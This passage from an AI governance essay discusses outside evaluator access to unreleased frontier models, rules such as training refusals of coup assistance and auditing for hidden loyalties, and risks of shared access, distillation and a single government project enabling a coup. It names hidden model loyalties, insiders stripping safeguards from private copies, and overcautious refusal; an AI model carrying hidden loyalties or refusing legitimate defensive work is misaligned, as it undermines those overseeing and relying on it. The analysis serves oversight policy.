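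**Access to internal models.** Tests of public products miss any model a developer hasn't released. The three strongest models in Anthropic's December 2026 charts were all unreleased, as 机器之心 points out. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), but the state laws in force don't fully solve this problem because a developer's own report can't replace testing by outsiders.

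In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it will let evaluators from several independent organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

Every such evaluator is another person who could leak the method, and one who works with several developers could carry ideas between them without meaning to. Developers therefore want control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic could remove evidence from METR's assessment, but METR kept the right to report the removals and to say whether its conclusions depended on the missing evidence.

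**Rules on who may direct the models.** Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and that independent teams check the systems for hidden loyalties. A company could also require several people to approve any use of its strongest models for sensitive work, and keep records that no single executive can delete. These rules would apply to a small team with a secret method as well as to a developer with a huge data centre.

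These rules would also slow down legitimate work, and an AI that refuses too readily might not help a government defend itself against a coup. More fundamentally, the people the rules restrict may be able to change them. A chief executive who controls the training process could remove the refusals from a private copy of the model. Someone outside the company therefore needs to be able to check which models exist and how people use them.

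If the leader shared access to its AI with courts, legislatures, the armed forces and competing companies, no small group would have AI that good to itself. The leader could still keep its method secret and cut off users who misused the model. But the power to cut off users is a form of control, and a government that depended on the leader's AI would be badly placed to oversee the leader. Rivals could also use their access to train their own models on the AI's outputs, a technique called distillation.

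Sharing the method would end that dependence. *AI 2040*, a plan by Kokotajlo and many co-authors, describes the United States and China being very open with each other about AI research, so that neither has to race against a secret lead. But if the method were as efficient as in the leak example, both governments would have to keep it from everyone else, and if either failed, dangerous models would become cheap for many others.

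A single government-run project would have fewer people to leak the method and no competitor to race against. Kokotajlo's original essay mentions a hopeful version, in which a project with safe AI helps the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised ones. But a single project would give its leaders the exclusive access that makes a coup possible, and the other developers who might have noticed or resisted a coup would no longer have comparable AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want any plan for a central project to include strong protections against a coup before the project starts.
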